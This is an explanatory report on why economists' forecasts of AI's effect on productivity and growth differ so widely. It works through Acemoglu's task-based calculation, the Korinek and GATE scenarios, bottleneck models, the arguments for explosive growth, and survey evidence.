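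## How much do economic forecasts depend on capabilities AI does not yet have?

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of about 30% a year. The forecasts differ partly because economists disagree about what AI will learn to do. They also disagree about how many businesses will use AI, how much money it will save them, and how much of the gain businesses will invest in more AI. The lowest of the well-known forecasts multiplies four numbers, so it is easy to see what each assumption contributes.

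### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released in 2024, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States over ten years. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem. If a task becomes slightly cheaper to do, TFP rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For example, a 10% saving on a task that makes up 1% of GDP raises TFP by 0.1%. Acemoglu therefore needs to know how much of GDP comes from tasks that AI will make cheaper, and how much cheaper they will become. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs:

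- Tasks worth 20% of GDP are exposed to AI, which means that AI could do them or speed them up.
- Businesses will find it profitable to automate 23% of the exposed tasks.
- AI will cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of what the tasks cost.

Multiplying them gives the gain over ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), which compares fourteen forecasts, lists an upper limit of 0.71% from the 2024 version. GDP would rise a little more than TFP, because businesses invest more when they become more productive. MIT Sloan puts Acemoglu's figure for GDP at about 1%.

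Erdil reconstructs the calculation with rounder numbers. He takes a 30% saving on labour and assumes that labour is half the cost, so the whole task becomes 15% cheaper. A business can then do 1/0.85 = 1.176 times as much for the same money, a productivity gain of 17.6%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% = 0.8%

Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to "LLMs [large language models], but better". But he argues that within ten years AI will do many tasks that language models could not do at all when Acemoglu wrote.

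New capabilities would raise the first input, the share of exposed tasks. But that input can rise only fivefold, from 20% to 100%. The following illustration uses Erdil's version of the formula, and all rows except the first are invented:

| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Fall in total cost | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 23% | 15% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 8.3% |
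| 100% | 100% | 15% | 17.6% |

If AI could do every task but businesses used it as cautiously as Acemoglu expects, TFP would rise by about 4%. Moderate increases in all three inputs would raise it by about 8%. Erdil's objection is therefore strongest if new capabilities also make AI cheaper to adopt and more useful on each task. This is plausible, since an AI system that can finish a job by itself saves more than one that drafts part of it. But even the gain in the last row, spread over ten years, is only about 1.6 points a year.

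### Why Acemoglu's inputs are low

Acemoglu considered the possibility of new capabilities. In his column *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, which nhac.vn reposted, he writes that nobody can predict with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. He thinks the next ten years are easier to predict, because most of the economic effects in that time "must involve existing technologies and improvements to them".

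Much depends on whether newer AI models count as improvements to existing technology. The 20% figure comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks language models could speed up in 2023. Since then, developers have built models that complete long software tasks and help to prove major theorems. If these models are improvements to existing technology, then by Acemoglu's own reasoning the exposed share should be higher than 20%. If they are a new technology, they arrived well within the ten years his forecast covers.

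The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated how many of the tasks that vision systems could do would be worth automating. The proportion worth automating may be higher for language models, because millions of users can share one model, whereas a business often has to pay for a vision system adapted to its own premises. Cunningham's summaries show that the Penn Wharton Budget Model and an International Monetary Fund study of Europe also use the 23% figure. Because all three forecasts rely on the same estimate of adoption, their low results are weaker evidence than they would be if the forecasts had used separate estimates.

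Acemoglu also considers why his estimate might be too high. The studies that measured AI's benefits mostly covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on hard tasks, where the right decision depends on context. Allowing for this lowers his 2024 estimate to less than 0.53%. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in ...", he said, though he found it disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

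*contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the formula is simple but objects to how widely Acemoglu applies it. The post argues that he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. Hulten's theorem applies to savings on tasks that people already do, so it cannot measure the value of a new medicine or the effect of faster research on later growth.

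### The same formula with ten times the result

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and forecast about ten times as much growth. The MIT Stone Center sets out the two calculations side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
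| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

On a logarithmic scale, the difference in exposure accounts for almost half of the gap, and the difference in adoption for a third. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) also used the work of Eloundou and colleagues, but got a higher exposure by counting tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software, not by imagining a more capable AI. So most of the tenfold disagreement comes from how economists interpret evidence about AI that already existed.

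In a later column, *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion and Bunel say that the formula could give anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on how the evidence is interpreted. The lowest figure is Acemoglu's forecast.

They also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. This gives 0.8 percentage points a year based on digital technology in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 based on electricity in Europe in the 1920s. The method avoids the uncertain inputs but assumes that AI is comparable to electricity, which is part of what economists dispute.

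A third estimate, by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in 2023, is larger and uses even simpler arithmetic. They assumed that AI would make people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and that such work makes up 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives an 18% gain, which they spread over ten years. Their estimate requires nearly all cognitive workers to benefit from AI, but it doesn't require AI that can do a cognitive worker's whole job.

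### Why the formula fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it treats the effect of a change as proportional to the change's size. It is accurate for small changes because they barely alter a task's share of total spending. If a task becomes much cheaper, its share can change a great deal, and multiplying by the original share no longer gives an accurate estimate.

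Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily businesses shift towards whatever has become cheaper. If σ is below 1, businesses spend a smaller share of their money on a task as its price falls. For example, an accounting firm that can check invoices for almost nothing does not check a thousand times as many, so each further saving on invoices adds less to the economy than the one before.

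Suppose that tasks making up a quarter of all costs become cheaper, and that σ is 0.5. If c is the new cost of those tasks as a fraction of the old cost, the cost of producing one unit of output falls from 1 to:

P = (0.75 + 0.25 × √c)²

The exact productivity gain is 1/P − 1. This table compares it with two versions of the approximation, one that multiplies by the cost saving, as Acemoglu does, and one that multiplies by the productivity gain on the task, as Erdil does:

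| Fall in cost on a quarter of tasks | Using the cost saving | Using the productivity gain | Exact result, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 23% | 225% | 45% |
| 99% | 25% | 2,475% | 66% |

For a 15% saving, the two versions of the formula give similar results. For a 99% saving, one version gives a gain of 25% and the other makes the economy almost 26 times as productive, and neither is close to the exact answer. The formula therefore suits the AI that Acemoglu describes, but it can't be used to work out what would happen if AI did a large part of all work at a tiny fraction of the present cost.

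### Hard tasks and harder tasks

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) summarises how Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about which tasks AI can learn. Acemoglu calls a task easy if it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the result, as in transcribing a recording. A hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire, depends on context, and it may take years to find out whether someone did it well. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what the average person does.

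Korinek thinks that the difficulty of tasks varies continuously, and that AI will reach harder tasks as its developers use more compute. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do all the work people do. They rank tasks by the amount of computation each requires. AI can do every task up to a threshold, called the automation index, which rises exponentially, in line with past growth in compute.

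How much of the economy AI can take over then depends on how tasks are spread along this scale, and especially on whether there is a most complex task. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose AI can already do 20% of tasks. In one economy, the other 80% are spread evenly over the next eight orders of magnitude of compute. In another, each order of magnitude brings a tenth of the remaining tasks within reach, without end:

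| Further compute | Tasks evenly spread, with an upper limit | A tenth of the rest each time, no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 30% | 28% |
| 1,000× | 50% | 42% |
| 100,000,000× | 100% | 66% |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the two economies still look fairly similar. They differ enormously later, because only one of them runs out of work for people. Someone watching AI spread through the economy over the next few years might be unable to tell which kind they were living in.

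The growth rates in Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ just as much. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that output can continue to grow at about 2% a year if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. In the baseline AGI scenario, there is a limit and AI reaches it within 20 years, so growth rises to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Korinek and Suh chose the 20 years to match the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's upper estimate of when AGI will arrive. They did not measure how much compute a nurse's or a manager's work requires. The 18% figure follows from assuming full automation and is not evidence that full automation will happen.

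Recent progress partly supports each side. AI has become very good at finding mathematical proofs, even though the link between a mathematician's early choices and the final result is complicated. This complexity is therefore not the barrier that Acemoglu thought it was. His other criterion, an objective measure of success, has held up better. Proofs have such a measure, and METR found that AI still does worse at work that needs judgment. Much of health care, teaching and management needs judgment.

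An AI Frontiers article suggests using wages to test who is right. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay valuable, it says, Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks. But the same pattern could accompany very fast growth. In one scenario that Korinek later published with colleagues, pay for cognitive work ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, pay for other work 34% higher, and GDP 32% higher. Pay for other work rises because workers whom AI cannot replace become scarce. Falling pay for copywriters would therefore show that AI can do their work, but not how much the economy will gain.

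### Three scenarios for 2030

That scenario comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek now works at Anthropic, as do some of his co-authors, and the company has an obvious interest in how people see AI's economic importance. But they publish all their inputs, and their first-order formula is almost the same as Acemoglu's:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × tasks affected × share done with AI × gain on each

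They measure the gain on each task in logarithms, so 0.80 means that productivity rises by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. Labour's share is 60% throughout. These are their assumptions for the start of 2030 and the results of their full model, compared with an economy without AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
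| Gain on each, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the first-order formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, close to the full model's 13.4%. The formula would be much less useful for estimating GDP, which rises by 32%, more than twice as much as TFP. GDP rises more because the economy needs more machines when they take over work that people used to do, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. If businesses find it much harder to obtain more capital, GDP rises by 21% instead.

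The extreme scenario, with growth of 15% a year, depends more on AI getting better at known tasks than on its learning new kinds of task. Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics, and the scenario's 50% of tasks is near the top of the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for language models with suitable software. The scenario is extreme because it assumes that by 2030 AI more than doubles productivity on these tasks, businesses use it for most of them, and it usually needs no worker. AI would have to become much more reliable to make that possible.

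These calculations depend as much on whether people use AI as on what it can do. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that AI has no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. One of them, Peter McCrory, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

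Their starting figures also offer a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. For the middle of 2026, they estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks, that people use it for 10% of the work on those tasks, and that the gain each time is 0.30 to 0.45. The formula then gives:

0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%

With the higher gain, the result is 0.38%. Korinek and colleagues measure these gains from 2024, so AI would already have delivered about 40% to 60% of the increase Acemoglu expected over ten years. This is weak evidence that his forecast is too low, because the inputs are uncertain. Korinek and colleagues base the 14% on how people use Claude, and the 10% depends partly on a judgment about how to adjust business surveys. Still, his forecast will be hard to defend if adoption keeps rising and the savings on each task turn out to be real.

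### From compute to 30% growth

Korinek and Suh assume that AI's reach grows over time. Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), which Erdil and Besiroglu helped to build, tries to explain how. It has three parts, and the output of the last feeds back into the first:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Training compute determines what fraction of tasks AI can do. Inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
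3. AI, people and other capital together produce the economy's output, and part of that output pays for more investment in AI.

With its default settings, GATE gives growth of about 30% a year by 2035. According to Cunningham's summary, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

This feedback is what Acemoglu's formula lacks. He adds up savings that each happen once, so growth returns to normal when businesses have finished adopting AI. In GATE, people can use the extra output to build more AI workers, who produce still more output. If machines could do all the work, output would grow as fast as the stock of machines:

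growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Full automation does not guarantee rapid growth, however. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth 3.5 years of output and loses 5% of its value a year. If a quarter of output were invested, growth would be 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year. To reach 30%, an economy with the same depreciation could invest half of its output in capital worth about 1.4 years of output. Machines would have to become much more productive for their cost, and people would have to put off much of their consumption. GATE allows for both, because in the model research makes compute cheaper and high returns increase investment.

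One of GATE's least realistic assumptions is that a planner who knows the future chooses investment to benefit everyone in the long run. Such a planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Real investors do not know whether more compute will automate more tasks, and they do not receive all the benefits when it does. GATE includes optional settings for both problems. Uncertainty would probably reduce investment and slow automation.

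*GATE* lists other simplifications. The model leaves out shortages of training data. It assumes a fixed set of tasks that AI automates in a simple order, with no new tasks for people. It also omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which lowers its growth forecast. The link between compute and the tasks AI can do is the most important assumption and the hardest to check, because nobody has measured how much compute AI would need to do most jobs.

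Erdil does not treat the default result as his own forecast. He wrote of the United States over the next ten years, "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth". He said his timelines for such growth were longer and that the model might be wrong.

### How the forecasts compare

Cunningham's list also includes forecasts between these extremes. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth. They assume savings of about 30% on each task but allow for slow-growing industries taking up more of the economy. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect AI to add about 1.5 points a year to the growth of output per worker after most businesses have adopted it. The forecasts use different measures, so the numbers in this table are only roughly comparable:

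| Forecast | Size | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year of TFP | Businesses profitably automate 4.6% of tasks |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 points a year of TFP | AI saves 30% on the tasks it helps with |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year of TFP | Businesses profitably automate 30% of tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year of output per worker | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
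| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 18% over ten years, plus faster innovation | Cognitive workers become 30% more productive |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | 18% total growth a year | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, default settings | 30% total growth a year by 2035 | More compute lets AI do most tasks within two decades |

The forecasts fall into two widely separated groups. Economists can explain the differences among forecasts of up to roughly two or three points a year by how widely and how well people use AI that mostly helps them with existing work. The forecasts of 18% and 30% require AI that replaces most human labour, which no current system can do. Erdil's argument about new capabilities therefore matters most for deciding whether to take the second group seriously.

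### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to separate their forecasts of AI from their forecasts of the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

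- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can shorten years of research to months or days.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists on average gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They then forecast growth in US GDP, both overall and for each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in 2045–2049:

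| Group | Probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, all things considered | Growth after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists also forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029, only slightly above the 2.4% of the previous five years. Most therefore expect AI to improve a lot without changing growth much. Their main reason is that businesses took decades to make full use of electricity and computers. They also mention ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

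Growth of 3.5% would still make a large difference over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that it would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be with the growth economists expect overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* notes that the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. But 3.5% is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's baseline, even though AI in the rapid scenario already surpasses people at most tasks.

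The sample may not represent economists in general. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group the researchers chose for being well known. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it could not correct for the fact that people willing to spend eight hours on the subject may have been particularly interested in AI.

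### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham holds that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. This fits some published forecasts well. Acemoglu and Korinek both divide the economy into tasks and ask which ones machines will take over. Much of the gap between 0.07 points and 18% arises because Acemoglu assumes AI will affect about a twentieth of tasks, while Korinek and Suh assume it will do all of them. Cunningham's view fits the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's less well, because they disagree mainly about the use and value of AI that already existed.

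Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by estimating how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different views of AI progress and how much came from different views of its economic effects. They found that disagreement about the economic effects accounted for most of the variation.

The figures in the table above show why. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability to moderate or rapid progress, 61% and 62%. Yet if progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% and AI experts 5.3%. Someone who accepted the economists' growth forecasts but raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 34% would expect only about 0.2 percentage points more growth, because rapid progress adds about one point to the median forecast. Economists disagree by far more than that about how rapid progress would affect growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled the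 economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, a tenth of the probability lay above 8.4%.

This is good evidence against Cunningham's claim as a description of the people surveyed, but the survey's design may exaggerate the result. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2045–2049. Two people may both imagine rapid progress by 2030, but one may expect AI to improve little over the next 15 years while the other expects robots that can do every physical job. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI.

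The forecasts for 2025–2029 largely avoid this problem, and the groups are closer together in those years. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3%, and the median AI expert and superforecaster both expect 3.7%. Part of the wider gap by 2050 may therefore reflect different views of later AI, though economic differences also have more time to build up. A future survey could separate the two by describing AI's abilities in 2045 and asking for growth in the same years.

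## What decides how much a new capability adds to output?

People who expect the same progress in AI can still expect very different rates of economic growth, because the value of a new capability depends on the work that AI cannot yet do. A program that draws up house plans in seconds adds little to output if builders are booked for the next two years. Economists call such obstacles bottlenecks, and a simple economic model can show how much they matter.

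### A model of bottlenecks

Imagine an economy with many equally important tasks that complement one another, so that having more of one makes the others more valuable. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, plenty of one task is a poor substitute for another that is scarce. If xᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do, output is the harmonic mean of all the amounts:

Y = 1 / (average of 1/xᵢ)

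At first, people do one unit of each task, so output is 1. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free, which means that the economy can have any amount of them. For those tasks, 1/x falls to zero. If each of the other tasks keeps the same number of workers, 1/x stays at 1 for them, and the average falls to 1 − s. Output can then rise at most to:

Y = 1 / (1 − s)

This is 1.25 times the original output when 20% of tasks are free, 2 times at 50%, and 10 times at 90%.

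The limit is lower if AI does only ten times as much of each task as people did. It is much higher if the workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and output can rise to 1/(1 − s)²:

| Share of tasks AI takes over | AI does 10 times as much, workers stay | AI does unlimited amounts, workers stay | AI does unlimited amounts, workers move |
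|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.25× | 1.6× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 4× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× | 100× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× | 10,000× |

The last capabilities to arrive add the most to output. If workers stay where they are, making the first 10% of tasks free raises output by at most 11%. Going from 80% to 90% doubles output, although both steps cover the same number of tasks.

A sceptic can use this result to argue that AI could do half of all work for nothing and still only double output, and an optimist can reply that small effects today are weak evidence of how large the effects would be if AI could do nearly everything. The model also supports Erdil's claim that most of AI's value will come from things it cannot yet do. But it makes that value hard to assign to any one capability, because the step from 80% to 90% of work is worth so much only if AI can already do the first 80%.

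### Growth with weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They describe the tasks that only people can do as "weak links" and build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while services that improve slowly take up a growing share. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

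This could explain how automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and do unlimited amounts of them, while the displaced workers move to other tasks. Output then grows by 1/0.99² − 1, or about 2% a year, for as long as this continues. To raise growth to 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year.

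Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated that the United States would have missed 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. In their simulation where AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but only when machines take over the last weak links. That simulation gives infinite income around 2060, which is impossible, so the date marks the point where the model stops working.

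These dates are speculative. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and call this measurement "heroic". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously economists take weak links.

Under the model, automating the work that AI does best also adds only modestly to output. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* puts software at about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2%. If cognitive work makes up 30%, automating all of it would multiply GDP by at most 1/0.7, a 43% increase. Spread over ten years, that is about 3.6% a year. Neither figure includes the value of discoveries that AI makes for other industries, which could be much larger.

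### What changes if labour can be copied

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the best-known case for much faster growth. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. Their central argument is that labour, unlike the economy's other main inputs, cannot be increased quickly by reinvesting output. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not to produce more adults within a year or two. If AI could do people's work, the economy could expand its workforce by building more chips.

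Research makes this more powerful. Suppose the economy doubles its workers and machines. With the same technology, it can run two copies of every factory and office and so double its output. It also has twice as many researchers, and everyone can use their ideas at once. Erdil and Besiroglu take from earlier research an estimate of how strongly productivity responds to research, even though new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, output then rises roughly as:

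output ∝ (workers and machines)^(β + 0.32)

Here β measures how much output rises with workers and machines alone. If β is 1, doubling them raises output by a factor of 2^1.32, or 2.5. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The larger economy can double its AI workers again in less time, so growth speeds up. If land or other fixed resources reduce β to 0.6, doubling the inputs raises output only 1.9-fold, and growth does not keep accelerating because β is below the threshold of 0.68.

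Epoch AI identifies another source of increasing returns, in the way developers use compute. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model. It can also use the additional chips to train a better model, which does more work with each unit of inference compute. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, AI's output is proportional to:

I × Tᶜ

The value of c depends on how much inference compute developers can save by using more training compute. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests it is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute would quadruple AI's output. But developers can trade one kind for the other over only a few orders of magnitude, and more training probably stops helping with each task after some point.

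A large increase in AI's output may raise the economy's output only slightly. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does ten times as much of each as people did, and no workers move to other tasks. If AI's output on its tasks then quadruples, the economy's output rises by only 7%. If AI does 99% of tasks, the same increase roughly triples the economy's output. Epoch AI's argument therefore matters most when few bottlenecks remain.

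Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year. They assume that matching one person takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which cost about $15,000 in 2023. In a simple model without technological progress, the economy could grow that fast at that price if it invested at least 20% of its output. If matching a person took 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would bring that cost down to $15,000 within about a decade if prices kept halving every two and a half years.

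The price of robots could be a harder problem. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 but leave them out of their calculation. If every AI worker needed one, the economy would have to invest 83% of its output, according to their formula. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production should lower the price, but the cost of robots still makes their result much less certain for physical work.

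### How much people can do about bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a time without full automation. In their example, AI automates 90% of tasks and output rises 100-fold, as in the last column of the table above. If this happened within about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

That result requires workers to move freely to the remaining tasks. If they don't, output rises only tenfold. The elasticity matters just as much. Besiroglu suggested in 2023 that if AI did 75% of tasks, having ten times as many digital workers would be like doubling all human inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5, tripling AI's work on those tasks would be enough to double output. With an elasticity of one-third, no number of digital workers would quite double output unless people moved to the other tasks. If they did move, output could rise up to eightfold.

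Erdil and Besiroglu consider one-third a pessimistic value, because studies of how easily American businesses replace labour with capital find elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity in these studies differs from the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, businesses use more of them on the same tasks and also use them for more tasks. The measured figure includes both responses, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower.

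### Three objections and the replies

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth. One of the most serious is that some inputs are hard to increase quickly. They reply that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover under 2% of habitable land, so growth could continue for a long time before reaching those limits. But these figures don't show how quickly people can build what they need to use the energy. Delivery times for some gas turbines have already risen from two years to more than five, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI and the American economy.

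Experiments also take time. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how far AI could shorten them. Clancy said that crops have to grow, diseases have to progress and engineers have to launch rockets to see whether they explode. Besiroglu replied that a richer economy could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, design more informative experiments and replace others with simulations. Clancy thought these answers plausible but speculative. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow explosive growth, though he did not expect any single obstacle to prevent it.

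Another objection is that machines may take over tasks too slowly. Clancy noted that dock work, assembly lines and calculation all passed largely to machines without any acceleration in growth. Besiroglu answered that engineers had to redesign each of those activities separately, whereas developers could make one AI model capable of many jobs by adding compute. He and Erdil also argue that even a steady pace of automation would eventually produce very fast growth. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of the original tasks each year and workers move to the rest:

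| Share already automated | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |

In this example, growth passes 30% a year only when about 8% of tasks remain, which takes more than 90 years. The calculation is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks rule out explosive growth for ever, but not to Clancy's view that there may always be tasks that people want other people to do or that laws reserve for them.

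Regulation is the third objection. Doctors, lawyers and builders need licences, and new medicines need official approval. Erdil and Besiroglu think the potential gains from AI are so large that governments would struggle to hold them back. Their main historical example is England, which from the 1780s restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers evaded the rules, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. However, England was trying to stop other countries from using its inventions. A rule that a human doctor must sign every prescription is easier to enforce, because hospitals operate in the open and can lose their licences.

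After weighing all nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50% if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives. The debate used a stricter definition, which required growth at ten times the usual rate for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of that at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10–20%. Besiroglu and Clancy were discussing the same hypothetical AI, so they disagreed almost entirely about bottlenecks.

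### What AI had added by late 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has so far had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs across the whole economy. They expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. They published the paper in November but did most of the analysis in June, and they do not speak for the Federal Reserve.

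AI can add to measured output in several ways, some of which don't depend on its being useful. Building data centres counts towards GDP even if nobody ever runs a model in them. Companies planned more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, according to 金融界, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. But much of the money goes to imported chips and equipment, which add to other countries' output.

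In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect on American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, and estimated that it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the effect to 0.6%. Carollo and colleagues put imports at about half of data-centre spending, which would make the direct effect roughly twice as large. On either estimate, a large part of the spending goes on imports and so adds nothing to American output.

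Carollo and colleagues find that AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast and now makes up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. It grew faster in 2025 than optimistic forecasters expected. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may gain much more or much less than that. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells the same amount of legal advice as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises and the law firm's falls. GDP increases only if somebody produces more, for example because the law firm's staff use the time they save to take on new clients.

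The gains people get from using AI are harder to measure. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. EIG, a US economic research organisation, notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small and Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often. AI therefore probably didn't start the acceleration, though it may be contributing now.

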